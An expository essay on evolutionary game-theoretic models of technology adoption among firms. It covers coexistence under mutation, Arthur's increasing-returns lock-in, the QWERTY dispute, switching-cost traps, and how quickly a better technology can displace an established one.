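In the example this is 0.05βZ, or about 0.5 at β = 0.1 and 5 at β = 1. It is 16 times as high towards all-L, so when the mixture breaks down, it nearly always ends at all-H.

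The escape time grows exponentially with the barrier. A barrier of 0.5 contributes a factor of about 1.6, and one of 5 contributes a factor of about 150. These factors alone don't give the escape time, because even a market with no barrier takes time to drift to a single technology. By direct computation, a market that starts with 80 H-firms and has no mutation becomes uniform after about 109 revisions per firm at β = 0.1, compared with about 100 if firms ignored profits. Profit therefore does little to prolong coexistence at β = 0.1, although it does determine which technology survives. At β = 1 the time is about 830 revisions per firm, and doubling the number of firms would lengthen it roughly a hundredfold.

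Differentiation games generally follow this pattern. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, found that fixation is slow when the stable state is a mixture and fast when at least one uniform state is stable. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) describes coexistence as the case where finite and infinite models differ most. It reconciles them on the grounds that the mixture, though temporary, lasts for a time that grows exponentially with the population. Whether 100 firms count as many or few therefore also depends on β. The mixture is about as fragile with ten firms at β = 1 as with 100 firms at β = 0.1.

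If each firm reconsiders its technology once a year, 109 revisions per firm take more than a century, even in the weak case. I expect most product markets to disappear sooner, so the mixture is the more useful prediction for a market that starts near it, regardless of the model's outcome in the very long run.

### How rare is rare enough?

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, worked out when the shortcut is accurate. They measure its error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and approximate stationary probabilities of each state. For every two-strategy game except coexistence games (the differentiation games of the adoption model), a mutation rate below the order of 1/(Z ln Z) is enough. For coexistence games, the rate must be below the order of Z^(−1/2)e^(−Z), a condition that is necessary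 but may not be sufficient.

With Z = 100, the first expression is 0.0022 and the second is about 4 × 10^(−45). Both describe how the requirement scales with population size and are not numerical thresholds. Read as a threshold, the second would rule out the shortcut for any market that could exist. The proof takes Z to be large compared with β times the payoffs, sets β to 1, and drops constants, including the one in the exponent. Wu and colleagues give the fuller expression in their appendix, and for the example its exponent is 4.9β where the headline formula has 100. They also note that the milder bound applies to all games if Zβ is of order 1. Zβ is 1 at β = 0.01, 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 1, so the imitation strengths used by Ogbo and her co-authors range from values where the milder bound always applies to values where the stricter one can apply.

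The milder figure, 1/(Z ln Z), also needs care, because Wu and colleagues multiply it by the acceptable error and by other constants. For 100 firms it is about 0.0022, and at that mutation rate a market of firms that ignored profits would have both technologies in use about 85% of the time.

Calculating the example itself is more informative. The table gives approximate values for 100 firms, where a mutation means switching to the other technology.

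| Mutation rate per revision | Average share of H, β = 0.1 | Time with both in use, β = 0.1 | Average share of H, β = 1 | Time with both in use, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 68% | over 99% | 78% | over 99% |
| 0.001 | 88% | 68% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.0001 | 98% | 12% | 86% | 76% |
| 0.00001 | 99.7% | 1% | 96% | 23% |
| Limit of 0 | 99.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The market stays uniform 95% of the time only if the mutation rate is below about 0.00004 at β = 0.1 and 0.000002 at β = 1. These limits are strict, though far less so than 10^(−45). At a rate of 0.00001, with 100 firms each revising once a year, a firm would choose a technology without copying another firm once every thousand years on average.

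A common rule of thumb is that mutations are rare if their rate is below 1/Z², which is 0.0001 here. This threshold is based on the time a newcomer needs to take over when profits do not matter. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, show numerically that the rule fails in coexistence games once selection is strong, because fixation times become "astronomical" and the population stays mixed. The third row of the table shows the same failure on a smaller scale, with the rule passable at β = 0.1 but useless at β = 1.

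The large-population figure of 80% is also wrong in the top row, where mutation is frequent and imitation is weak. The average share of H there is 68%, because random switching pulls the market towards an even split. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2006) simulated a comparable game with 200 players and a mutation rate of 0.01. Under weak selection the population was most often near an even split, and under stronger selection it moved towards the equilibrium of about 86%. The 80% mixture is a good description only if mutation is rare enough not to outweigh the pull of profit but common enough to bring back a technology that has died out.

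### What holds at any mutation rate

H has more than half of the market, on average, in every cell of the table. This follows from a proof by Antal and colleagues that the condition a(Z − 2) + bZ > cZ + d(Z − 2) determines which of two strategies is more abundant at any mutation rate and any imitation strength. An earlier result by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), which economists use for long-run selection in matching games, required mutation to be vanishingly rare.

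The proof uses symmetry. If the two sides of the condition are equal, H's advantage when it has k users equals L's advantage when L has k users, so Δ(k) = −Δ(Z − k). A step up from k is then as likely as a step down from Z − k. The long-run distribution is therefore symmetric about Z/2, and each technology's average share is one half. From this point of equality, raising a or b makes every step up more likely, which lifts H's average share above one half, and raising c or d lifts L's.

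The argument requires that profits add up over two-firm contests, that the revision rule depend only on the profit difference, and that mutation be equally likely in both directions. The Fermi rule satisfies this. The standard Moran process, a model of reproduction in which success is proportional to payoff, does so only under weak selection. The theorem shows which technology is ahead but not by how much, and the size of the lead is where the shortcut and the large-population equation disagree.

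### The published adoption results

Both adoption studies use the shortcut with 100 firms. In 2020 Ogbo and colleagues used it to calculate all their strategy frequencies and average payoffs, and stated that it applies "well beyond" the strict limit of rare mutation. In 2025 Ogbo and colleagues repeated this claim and used the shortcut with β = 0.1.

*Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) argues that the shortcut can predict the most frequent strategy even at mutation rates where the population is seldom uniform. The claim is defensible if it is limited to which strategy is most common, and the example supports it for H and L. The paper also derives conditions by comparing fixation probabilities between pairs of strategies. These are fairly safe too, since the theorem of Antal and colleagues extends the ranking to any mutation rate for two strategies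 in two-firm games.

I am less sure of rankings among the eight strategies of the agreement models, which the theorem does not cover, and of rankings in group games. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that with larger groups, even two strategies can change rank as selection gets stronger, and that the ranking can depend on the exact copying rule.

The average payoffs deserve the most suspicion, because they are the baseline for judging agreements. In the b_H = 3 market at α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the shortcut predicts that nearly every firm uses H and earns 0.5. In the mixture, firms earn 0.8. Two firms that agree to use different technologies and share the proceeds equally get (3 − ε)/2 each, where ε is the cost of the arrangement. At ε = 1, each firm gains 0.5 over the all-H market but only 0.2 over the mixture. If ε is between 1.4 and 2, firms in the agreement earn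 more than in the all-H market but less than in the mixture.

The gap widens as competition gets fiercer. Under the shortcut at α = 0.2, firms without an agreement lose 0.4 each, whereas in the mixture they earn 0.44. The barrier protecting the mixture also rises, to about 2.5 at β = 0.1 and 25 at β = 1. The b_H = 6 market avoids this problem at α = 0.5, because H dominates and both methods put nearly all firms on H, but not below α = 1/3, where it also becomes a differentiation game. The 2020 paper therefore probably overstates the benefits of agreements at low α, most of all at β = 1.

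## When does a whole population get stuck with one technology?

In the adoption game, firms never become locked in to L, because a firm whose rivals use L always gains by switching to H. Lock-in instead requires increasing returns to adoption, meaning that each user's payoff from a technology rises as others adopt it.

### Where increasing returns come from

One reason a technology becomes more valuable as more firms use it is compatibility. A fax machine is useless to a firm unless others have one. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic-history site EH.net, notes that a gauge is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with use it. Complementary products have an indirect effect. When more people own a type of computer, developers write more software for it, and the software attracts more buyers. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro distinguished direct from indirect network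 effects in 1985 (Kikuchi 2026, *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems*).

Learning can produce increasing returns even if users never connect with each other. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved quickly once early designs had spent time in the air. Other technologies have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as it spreads because builders use up the good dam sites.

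Increasing returns can lock a population into the worse technology, but they don't always. Suppose technology A is worth 3 to a firm on its own and B is worth 2, and each is worth up to 2 more if everyone else uses it. If a share x of firms uses A, a firm earns 3 + 2x from A and 2 + 2(1 − x) from B. These are equal at x = 0.25, so this is a matching game with a tipping share of 25%. In an all-B market, every firm earns 4. A firm that switches to A alone earns 3, although all firms would earn 5 if they switched together.

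If the network benefit falls from 2 to 0.8, firms in an all-B market earn 2.8 while a lone A-firm still earns 3, so A takes over from any starting mix. The all-A and all-B markets are both stable only when the network benefit is larger than the difference in stand-alone value, which is 1 here.

### Arthur's model

We can use the tipping share to predict where a market will go from a given starting point, but a new market has no users of either technology. Arthur's model, which became widely known through a 1989 journal article, describes how such a market gets its first users. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose A or B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. Each adopter of a technology adds a fixed amount to its value for later adopters. Unlike the firms in the replicator equation, adopters never revise their choice.

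Suppose that each kind of adopter prefers its own technology by 4 and that each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 to its payoff. As long as neither technology is far ahead, everyone chooses their favourite, so A's lead (the number of A-users minus the number of B-users) goes up or down by one with equal probability. When A leads by 4, a B-leaning adopter is indifferent, and we assume they still pick B. At a lead of 5, the extra users outweigh the taste for B, so both kinds choose A from then on and the lead only grows. B locks in at a lead of 5 in the same way.

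The probability that A wins follows from the averaging argument used for fixation. At any lead, it is the average of the probabilities one step up and one step down, so it rises in a straight line from 0 at B's lock-in point to 1 at A's. If A locks in at a lead of m and B at a lead of n, A wins a market that starts level with probability n/(m + n). A similar calculation shows that lock-in takes m × n adoptions on average. If both leads are 5, each technology wins half the time, and lock-in takes 25 adoptions on average. One market in 16 locks in after five adoptions, because the first five arrivals are all of one kind.

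Unequal preferences move the lock-in points:

| A-leaning adopters prefer A by | B-leaning adopters prefer B by | A locks in at a lead of | B locks in at a lead of | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 25 |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 70% | 21 |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 80% | 16 |
| 60 | 20 | 21 | 61 | 74% | 1,281 |

In the second row, A wins more often because people with only a slight preference for B give it up early. In the online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, indifferent adopters choose at random, which would raise A's chance of winning from 70% to 73%.

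This payoff asymmetry makes A more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. If adopters get 0 from the technology they like less, before counting the other users, their average payoff is 3 in an all-A market and 1 in an all-B market. The market still locks in to B three times in ten. The last row shows that weakening network effects relative to tastes delays lock-in a great deal but hardly changes each technology's odds of winning.

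The number of people on each side can matter more than how strongly they feel. If s is the number of B-leaning adopters for each A-leaning one, the chance that A wins becomes

(1 − sⁿ) / (1 − sᵐ⁺ⁿ).

If the preferences are again 6 and 2 but only 40% of adopters lean towards A, an all-A market would still be worth twice as much on average as an all-B market (2.4 against 1.2). Yet A now wins only 28% of the time, because each arrival counts as one adoption, however much that adopter cares.

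A population can lock in to an inferior technology without any chance events. Suppose all adopters are alike, A starts at 10 and gains 1 per adoption, and B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first adopter picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later adopter picks A too. By the third adopter, A is worth 12, while B would have been worth 14 if the first two had chosen it. Each adopter takes the better option available at the time, and the whole sequence is predictable from the starting values and gains.

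Arthur contrasts this with technologies whose value falls as they spread. Adopters then move to whichever technology is behind, so the lead stays within fixed limits, and with equal numbers of each kind of adopter the shares settle at one half. The differentiation games in the earlier sections correct themselves in a similar way. If value doesn't depend on adoption, everyone follows their own taste and the shares again approach one half. Early accidents have a lasting effect on the shares only in the increasing-returns case, which economists call path-dependent.

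Small subsidies also stop working after lock-in. In the market with preferences of 4 and 4, a subsidy of 1 on B would bring back the B-leaning adopters when A has just reached a lead of 5, but 45 adopters later the subsidy would have to be 46.

The result depends on returns that keep growing. If a technology stopped improving after its fourth user, the difference in network value could never exceed 4, no one would abandon their favourite, and both technologies would last. Arthur notes more generally that technologies can share a market when the gains from learning run out. As in the matching game, the total benefit from other users must be larger than the preference it has to overcome, which here comes from taste rather than stand-alone value.

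### What firms know about each other

Adopters in Arthur's model consider only current users. Buyers of a real standard also care about who will use it later, so a technology can win because people expect it to. Katz and Shapiro showed in 1986 that a market may fail to adopt a superior technology because users do not coordinate.

Lock-in depends heavily on what the firms know. Suppose two firms both use B in the first matching game and earn 4 each. If they move in turn and know each other's payoffs, the first can safely switch to A, because the second will then earn 5 by following and only 2 by staying with B. The same reasoning, worked back from the last mover, applies to any number of firms if their losses during the change are small. A few well-informed firms can therefore escape lock-in if they all prefer A.

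Firms that all prefer A may still stay with B if they are unsure about each other. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied standardisation in 1985 with firms that had private information about the value of a technology. In the example, a firm that cannot reverse its move earns 5 if its rival follows and 3 if not, so it switches only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to follow. Two firms that both want A will stay with B if each sees only a 40% chance that the other will follow.

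Some evidence suggests that such traps exist. Kikuchi cites Crouzet and colleagues (2023), who found that a temporary cash shortage in India led to a lasting rise in the use of digital wallets. They attribute 45% of the response to users making the wallets more valuable to one another. If the market had only one stable state, the rise should have faded after the shortage ended.

### The QWERTY dispute

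The best-known claim of lock-in to an inferior technology concerns the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, tells how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys in the years before 1873 to stop the type bars from jamming, and how Remington bought the manufacturing rights. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without type bars were appearing. Some had the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, enough to spell more than 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY too.

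David's explanation starts with touch typing, which developed on Remington machines in the late 1880s. A typist's skill was useful only on a matching keyboard, so employers bought the keyboard that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn it. The cost of using a system fell as more people adopted it. Retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David argues that this locked the industry into the wrong system.

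The evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system came largely from tests of a keyboard that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the efficiency gain repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. Arthur mentions a reported speed advantage of 35% for Dvorak's keyboard.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing experiments and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior. They retold the case in Reason magazine as *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards, and their average speed rose from 32 to 56 words a minute, a 75% gain. A group of 18 who practised on QWERTY improved by only 28%. But the study compared the first test with the last for the Dvorak typists, and the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four for the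 QWERTY typists. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, ran the experiment himself.

Their best evidence is a test that the US government's General Services Administration commissioned in the mid-1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. The sample was small, but the design was much better than the Navy's because both groups trained at the same time. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training. The study had no QWERTY group for comparison, so practice may account for some or all of the gain.

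If the keyboard accounted for the whole difference, a typist would need 4,000 hours of typing, about two years of full-time work, to make up for the 104 hours. With a 35% advantage, it would take 300 hours, or less than two months. Employers' choices are therefore evidence of how large the advantage was. David points out that a firm has little reason to pay for skills its typists can take elsewhere. This could explain why firms passed up an investment that took two years to pay off, but it would not explain well why they passed up one that paid off in ten days.

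Anyone can now change the layout of a computer keyboard, so a person who types mainly on their own machine does all the work of learning Dvorak and gets all the benefit. Few people switch, and compatibility can't be what stops them. The remaining explanations are the effort of relearning and a benefit that is probably small.

*At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David, 1999) replied to the critics by distinguishing the evidence needed for path dependence from that needed for market failure. To show path dependence, one must identify a point at which several stable paths were open and something other than their long-run merits decided between them. To show market failure, one must also show that the forces behind those paths prevented prices from guiding people to the best one. The direction of clock hands, one of Arthur's examples, is path-dependent in this sense. Some early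 clocks ran anticlockwise, including one from 1433 in Florence cathedral, but it would be hard to argue that anyone lost when that convention died out after about 1550.

David also objects to treating the absence of switching as proof of efficiency. If market failure means that people have no private reason to leave a bad standard, their staying with it doesn't prove that it is efficient. This objection holds for a technology whose value depends on other users. It is much weaker for a large typing pool or a person at home, who could switch without waiting for anyone else.

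David also asks why only those who doubt that markets reach the best outcome should have to measure the loss. This is a fair question about markets in general, but he wrote in his 1985 article that the industry had chosen the wrong system, and the experiments do not support the claim that the loss was large.

Later work has questioned whether QWERTY was an accident. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that the layout and its foreign versions, such as AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and technical problems. QWERTY could still be a case of lock-in. Arthur describes the most common real case as a technology that people adopt for good reasons and keep after conditions change. A layout that suited the machines of the 1870s could have outlived its purpose, though the typing tests give little sign that it became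 much of a burden.

A broader disagreement is about who has a reason to break a lock-in. Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can cut prices or pay early users. In Reason, Liebowitz and Margolis object that real entrepreneurs do such things and that theories of lock-in leave them out. The owner of a better technology could offer training or sell at a loss until the market tips. Lock-in to an inferior technology should therefore last longest where no one can profit from ending it. This is more likely when the technology is an open convention than a product, when it has many small users rather than a few large ones, and when the losses matter in total but are too small for any one user to act on. QWERTY fits the first two conditions, but there is little evidence that it fits the third. Even without an owner, occasional mistakes by users can eventually tip a market.

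### Lock-in from switching costs

Radi and Westerhoff (2025), in *The green transition of firms*, show that the cost of changing technology can be enough to keep firms stuck with one technology, even when their profits do not depend on each other. Their model has two firms that use either a green or a brown (polluting) technology. Each period a firm draws a new manager at random from its own pool of candidates, some of whom favour green and some brown. The pool then shifts towards the type with the higher expected profit, counting the cost of any change of technology. A parameter β sets how strongly the pool shifts, so it plays the role of imitation strength.

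In one of their examples, green earns 0.95 per period, brown earns 1, and switching either way costs 0.3. If a share y of the pool is pro-green, the firm is currently green with probability y. Staying green is then better by 0.25, since switching to brown would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. With probability 1 − y the firm is brown, and staying brown is better by 0.35. Weighted by their probabilities, the two advantages are equal at y = 0.35/0.6, or about 58%, which is the tipping share when β is close to 0. Above this share, green survives even though it is less profitable.

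At β = 4, the value in the example, the tipping share is 64%. It approaches 100% as β grows, so stronger selection makes it harder for the less profitable technology to survive. If the two profits are swapped, so that green earns 1 and brown 0.95, the tipping share at β = 4 is 36%. Green then still disappears if it starts below 36%, even though it is more profitable.

Each technology's advantage comes from the firm's own past, though it resembles a network effect, where the advantage would come from other firms. When more managers in the pool are pro-green, the firm is more likely to have already bought green equipment, so a pro-brown manager more often has to pay to switch.

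The result also depends on short horizons. Managers serve for one period and weigh the full switching cost of 0.3 against one period's profit. With a profit gap of 0.05, switching to the better technology would pay for itself in six periods. A firm that planned further ahead than that and did not discount the future heavily would switch. The model therefore fits firms with impatient managers or tight credit better than firms that treat equipment as a long-term investment.

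Radi and Westerhoff then let each firm's profits depend on its rival's technology. Green technology earns a firm more when its rival also uses it, for example because suppliers gain experience, and this pushes the firms to choose the same technology. Brown technology earns a firm more when its rival is green, because in the model the threat of regulation fades as the industry gets cleaner. This second effect pushes the firms toward different technologies. Depending on the parameter values, the stable outcome can be both firms green, both brown, or one of each, and several of these can be stable at once.

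In this example all of them are stable:

| The firm's choice | Rival is green | Rival is brown |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 2.75 | 2.3 |
| Brown | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Green is more profitable than brown by 0.25 or 0.1, depending on the rival's choice. But switching to green costs 0.3, so a brown firm stays brown in either case. If a subsidy cut that cost below 0.1, the only stable outcome would be for both firms to be green.

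Network benefits help green but don't guarantee its success. In another of their examples, two green firms paired together earn 2.75 each and two brown firms 2.2 each, while in a mixed pair the green firm earns 2.05 and the brown one 2.5. Without switching costs, the tipping share would be 37.5% if both pools started with the same share of pro-green managers. The example's switching costs, 0.2 for going green and 0.1 for going brown, raise it to 50%.

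Radi and Westerhoff recommend a credible threat to tax brown production that stays in place however green the industry becomes, because a threat that fades as firms go green rewards the last firm for staying brown. A subsidy for switching makes green more likely to win, but guarantees it only if green is already more profitable. In the example where green earns 0.95 and brown earns 1, a subsidy covering the full cost of switching to green would cut the tipping share at β = 4 from 64% to 11%. Brown would still win if fewer than 11% of firms started green, whereas a tax of more than 0.35 on brown would ensure that green takes over from any starting share.

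### A model in which both technologies survive

Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues (2026), in *On a Coupled Adoption-Opinion Framework for Competing Innovations*, reach the opposite conclusion about lock-in. In their model, people first adopt one of two technologies through the influence of existing users, much as an infection spreads. Some users then become dissatisfied, at a fixed rate for each technology, and later switch to the rival. How quickly they switch depends on their opinion of the rival, which reflects their initial attitude, the opinions of others and the number of people who use it.

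Alutto and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium has any adoption, and that both technologies have users in it. Eventually everyone has tried at least one technology, and the number of people who leave technology 1 in each period must equal the number who leave technology 2. If 10% of technology 1's users and 5% of technology 2's users become dissatisfied each month, the flows balance only when technology 2 has twice as many users. Marketing and early leads have no effect on this ratio. In the paper's simulations, technology 2 overtakes an aggressively marketed rival even when it enters the market late.

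Opinions do affect how many people use either technology. Suppose 10% of the dissatisfied people who have left either technology move to its rival each month. At equilibrium, 20% of the population uses technology 1, 40% uses technology 2 and 40% is between the two. If better opinions of both technologies double the rate of moving, the shares of users rise to 25% and 50%, so the same campaign for both adds twice as many users to technology 2, the better one.

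The technologies coexist because dissatisfied users switch to the rival however few people use it, so a technology close to extinction still receives everyone who gives up on the leader. Random switching had the same effect in the finite markets of the previous section, where it brought back technologies that had died out. Such switching was rare there, but it is a regular part of the market here.

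The model has increasing returns too, since a technology's users attract new adopters and improve opinions of it, but having more users does not make existing ones less likely to leave. This is reasonable for streaming services, where subscribers get tired of the catalogue regardless of how many others subscribe, but doubtful for a payment system or a file format, where people stay because everyone else does. If users stopped leaving a technology once it had 90% of the market, it would eventually take the whole market and keep it. The same happens if users of one technology are never disappointed, because it keeps them all and gains everyone who leaves the other.

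The proof also covers only the market's equilibria. Alutto and colleagues have not proved that the market reaches an equilibrium from every starting point, although it does in their simulations.

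## How much better must a new technology be to displace an established one?

Suppose every firm in a market uses an old technology when a better one appears. In a matching game the first firms to switch lose money, so even a much better technology can fail to spread. A simple version of the game has the payoff gain, g, as its only parameter:

| | Other uses new | Other uses old |
|---|---|---|
| New | 1 + g | 0 |
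| Old | 0 | 1 |

With a share x of firms on the new technology, the new one earns (1 + g)x on average and the old one earns 1 − x. The two are equal at the tipping share,

x° = 1 / (2 + g).

| Payoff gain (g) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping share | 50% | 44% | 40% | 33% | 29% | 25% | 20% | 10% |

Each further improvement helps less. A technology with twice the old one's payoff has a tipping share of 33%, and one with three times the payoff has a tipping share of 25%. The share never reaches zero, because a lone adopter earns nothing from the new technology however good it is. So if firms only follow profit, no payoff gain is large enough to start a switch in this market. The first adopters must be firms that make mistakes, experiment or have unusual needs. Most of the theory is about how many such firms are needed and how long they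 take to appear.

### When the better technology is also the riskier one

In the table above, any positive g makes the new technology both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, since a mismatch is equally bad for both firms. Other payoff tables separate the two properties. Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, use this one, with the labels "new" and "old" added here:

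| | Other uses new | Other uses old |
|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0 |
| Old | 2 | 3 |

Each firm earns 4 if all firms use the new technology and 3 if all use the old one, so a complete switch raises earnings by a third. But a firm with the old technology earns 2 from a partner with the new one, while a firm with the new technology earns nothing from a partner with the old one. The new technology therefore earns more only when its share of firms exceeds the tipping point of 3/(2 + 3), or 60%. Against a partner equally likely to use either technology, the old one earns 2.5 on average and the new one 2.

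Evolution favours the old technology here, even though firms earn less when they all use it than when they all use the new one. The old technology takes over whenever fewer than 60% of firms start with the new one. It also prevails in the long run if firms' occasional mistakes move the market back and forth between everyone using the old technology and everyone using the new one.

How large would the payoff gain have to be to reverse this? In the notation of the two-firm game, with the new technology in the place of H, risk dominance requires a + b > c + d. Rearranged, the condition is

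g > (c − b) / d.

The improvement needed therefore depends on how each technology performs when the two firms choose differently. In the example, the payoff gain is only 1/3, but it would have to exceed 2/3 for the new technology to be risk-dominant. If the mismatch payoffs were reversed, so that the new technology earned 2 against the old one and the old one earned 0 against the new, the new technology would be risk-dominant as long as it paid more than 1 when shared, even if the old one paid more when shared. Compatibility with the old technology can therefore make up for much lower quality.

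### Counting the mistakes

Both uniform markets are stable in a matching game, so a market that reaches either one stays there unless firms make mistakes. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) added mutations, or mistakes, that can happen in every period and asked where a finite population then spends its time. In a related analysis published the same year, Peyton Young modeled players who respond to a limited sample of past choices. A state is stochastically stable if the fraction of time the population spends there stays above zero as the probability of a mistake goes to zero.

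With two technologies, the stochastically stable state can be found mostly by counting the mistakes needed to leave each state. In a market of ten firms with a payoff gain of 0.5, the tipping share is 40%. Each revising firm picks the technology that is more profitable at current market shares, except for a 1% chance of picking the other by mistake. When exactly four firms use the new technology, firms are indifferent and pick either one with equal probability.

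The market leaves the all-old state only if four firms adopt the new technology by mistake before the earlier ones switch back. It leaves the all-new state only if six firms return to the old technology in the same way. Each extra mistake required makes leaving about a hundred times less likely, so the all-new state should last roughly 100², or 10,000, times as long. The exact long-run ratio is about 9,800. As mistakes become rarer, the ratio grows without limit, and all-new is the only stochastically stable state.

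In a large population, the harder state to leave is the one with the risk-dominant technology, meaning the technology whose tipping share is below one half. With 100 firms and the 4/0/2/3 table, reaching the tipping share takes 60 mistakes from all-old but only 40 from all-new, so the old technology prevails. *Bandwagon effects and long run technology choice* (1998) applied this kind of analysis to technologies with network externalities.

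The number of mistakes needed to leave each state decides the outcome only if mistakes are about equally likely in both states. Suppose that, with 100 firms and a tipping share of 40%, firms mistakenly adopt the new technology once in 10,000 revisions but mistakenly return to the old one once in 100, perhaps because an unfamiliar system is easier to misjudge. The 40 mistakes needed to leave the all-old state have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰, while the 60 needed to leave the all-new state have a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁰. The all-new state is therefore much easier to leave. The old technology prevails even though fewer mistakes are needed to dislodge it, which cannot happen in a model where all mistakes are equally likely.

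### How long is the long run?

The obvious objection is that the switch takes too long. In the ten-firm example, the market takes an average of about 216,000 revisions per firm to go from all old to half new. If firms revise once a month, this is 18,000 years. With 20 firms and the same error probability, it takes about 19 billion revisions per firm, about 90,000 times longer, because eight mistakes must now occur close together. The wait grows exponentially with the number of firms, so "long run" predictions are no guide to what anyone will observe in an industry of substantial size.

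One way around this is to break up the journey. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, makes the point that evolution is faster when it can pass through a series of intermediate steady states. Suppose that getting from old to new takes 40 mistakes, but a hybrid technology lies halfway and each half of the journey takes 20. At an error probability of 1%, the single jump has a probability of the order of 10⁻⁸⁰ and each half-jump 10⁻⁴⁰. The market can rest at the hybrid for as long as it needs to, so the two half-jumps do not have to coincide. (Both waits are still absurdly long, but the saving is the square root of the whole.)

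Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, answered the objection differently. Stochastic stability describes the limit as mistakes disappear, and the long waits come from taking that limit. If mistakes stay reasonably common, the market may switch without a coincidence.

They use the logit rule in a market where every firm responds to the overall share. With an initial error rate of η and a share x of firms on the new technology, a revising firm chooses it with probability

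P(new) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − η)/η)^(1 − (2 + g)x)).

With η = 5% the number raised to a power is 19, and with η = 10% it is 9. For a payoff gain of 0.5, this gives:

| Share of firms on the new technology | Chance of choosing it, η = 5% | Chance of choosing it, η = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 16% |
| 20% | 19% | 25% |
| 30% | 32% | 37% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |

Adoption rises whenever the chance of choosing the new technology exceeds the share of firms already using it. At η = 10% this holds until adoption reaches about 95%, so the market moves steadily to that level without relying on chance. At η = 5% adoption stalls just below 10%, where as many firms switch back as adopt. To escape, adoption has to rise from there to about 25% by chance, and the wait for that grows exponentially with the number of firms.

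More noise speeds escape from the established technology because it removes the resting point where few firms use the new one. When a few firms adopt the new technology by mistake, the next firm loses less by doing the same. The logit rule makes mistakes more common when the loss is smaller, so more firms adopt. With enough noise, this feedback continues until the market tips. But a market with a 10% error rate never quite settles, and about one firm in 20 is on the worse technology at any time.

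Each payoff gain has a critical noise level. Below that level, the expected wait for the new technology to take over grows exponentially with the population, while above it the wait stays under a limit that does not depend on population size. At an error rate of about 12%, any positive payoff gain is enough to keep the wait under such a limit. At 5%, the required gain is about 0.74, calculated by finding where the low-adoption resting point disappears.

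Kreindler and Young show that the equations for firms that sometimes choose the wrong technology also describe a large market in which firms never make mistakes but have fixed private reasons to prefer one technology or the other. The model may therefore not require us to believe that firms err 5% or 10% of the time. In this interpretation, an error rate of 5% means that one firm in 20 would find the new technology worthwhile even if it were the only user. This seems plausible for many new products and is a more natural reading than carelessness. It also implies that a market of very similar firms is more likely to get stuck with the established technology than a varied one.

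### A limit that holds in any network

Real firms respond to their own suppliers, customers and partners, and nobody knows the full network of these links. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2012) prove a result that does not require this knowledge. It applies to regular networks, where every firm has the same number of links. If the payoff gain exceeds 0.83 and the error rate is at least 5%, the expected time until half the firms adopt the new technology stays below a fixed bound, however many firms there are.

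The requirement is only slightly stricter than the 0.74 for a market in which every firm responds to every other. Without noise, the guarantee requires a much larger payoff gain. If each firm has at most D links, a gain above D − 2 ensures that a firm will adopt the new technology once a single neighbour has. For firms with 25 links each, this condition requires the new technology to be worth more than 24 times the old one.

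The proof depends on eliminating the network from the analysis. A revising firm chooses the new technology with probability f(x) when a share x of its neighbours use it. This share varies between firms, but in a regular network its average equals the overall share of adopters, because each adopter has the same number of neighbours. The expected change in adoption depends on the average of f(x) over all firms, which could be low for some arrangements of adopters.

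To find out how low, Kreindler and Young replace the S-shaped f with the highest convex curve that lies on or below it. For a convex curve, the average of the values is never less than the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). So for every arrangement of links and adopters, the expected rise in adoption is at least the height of the convex curve at the overall share, minus that share.

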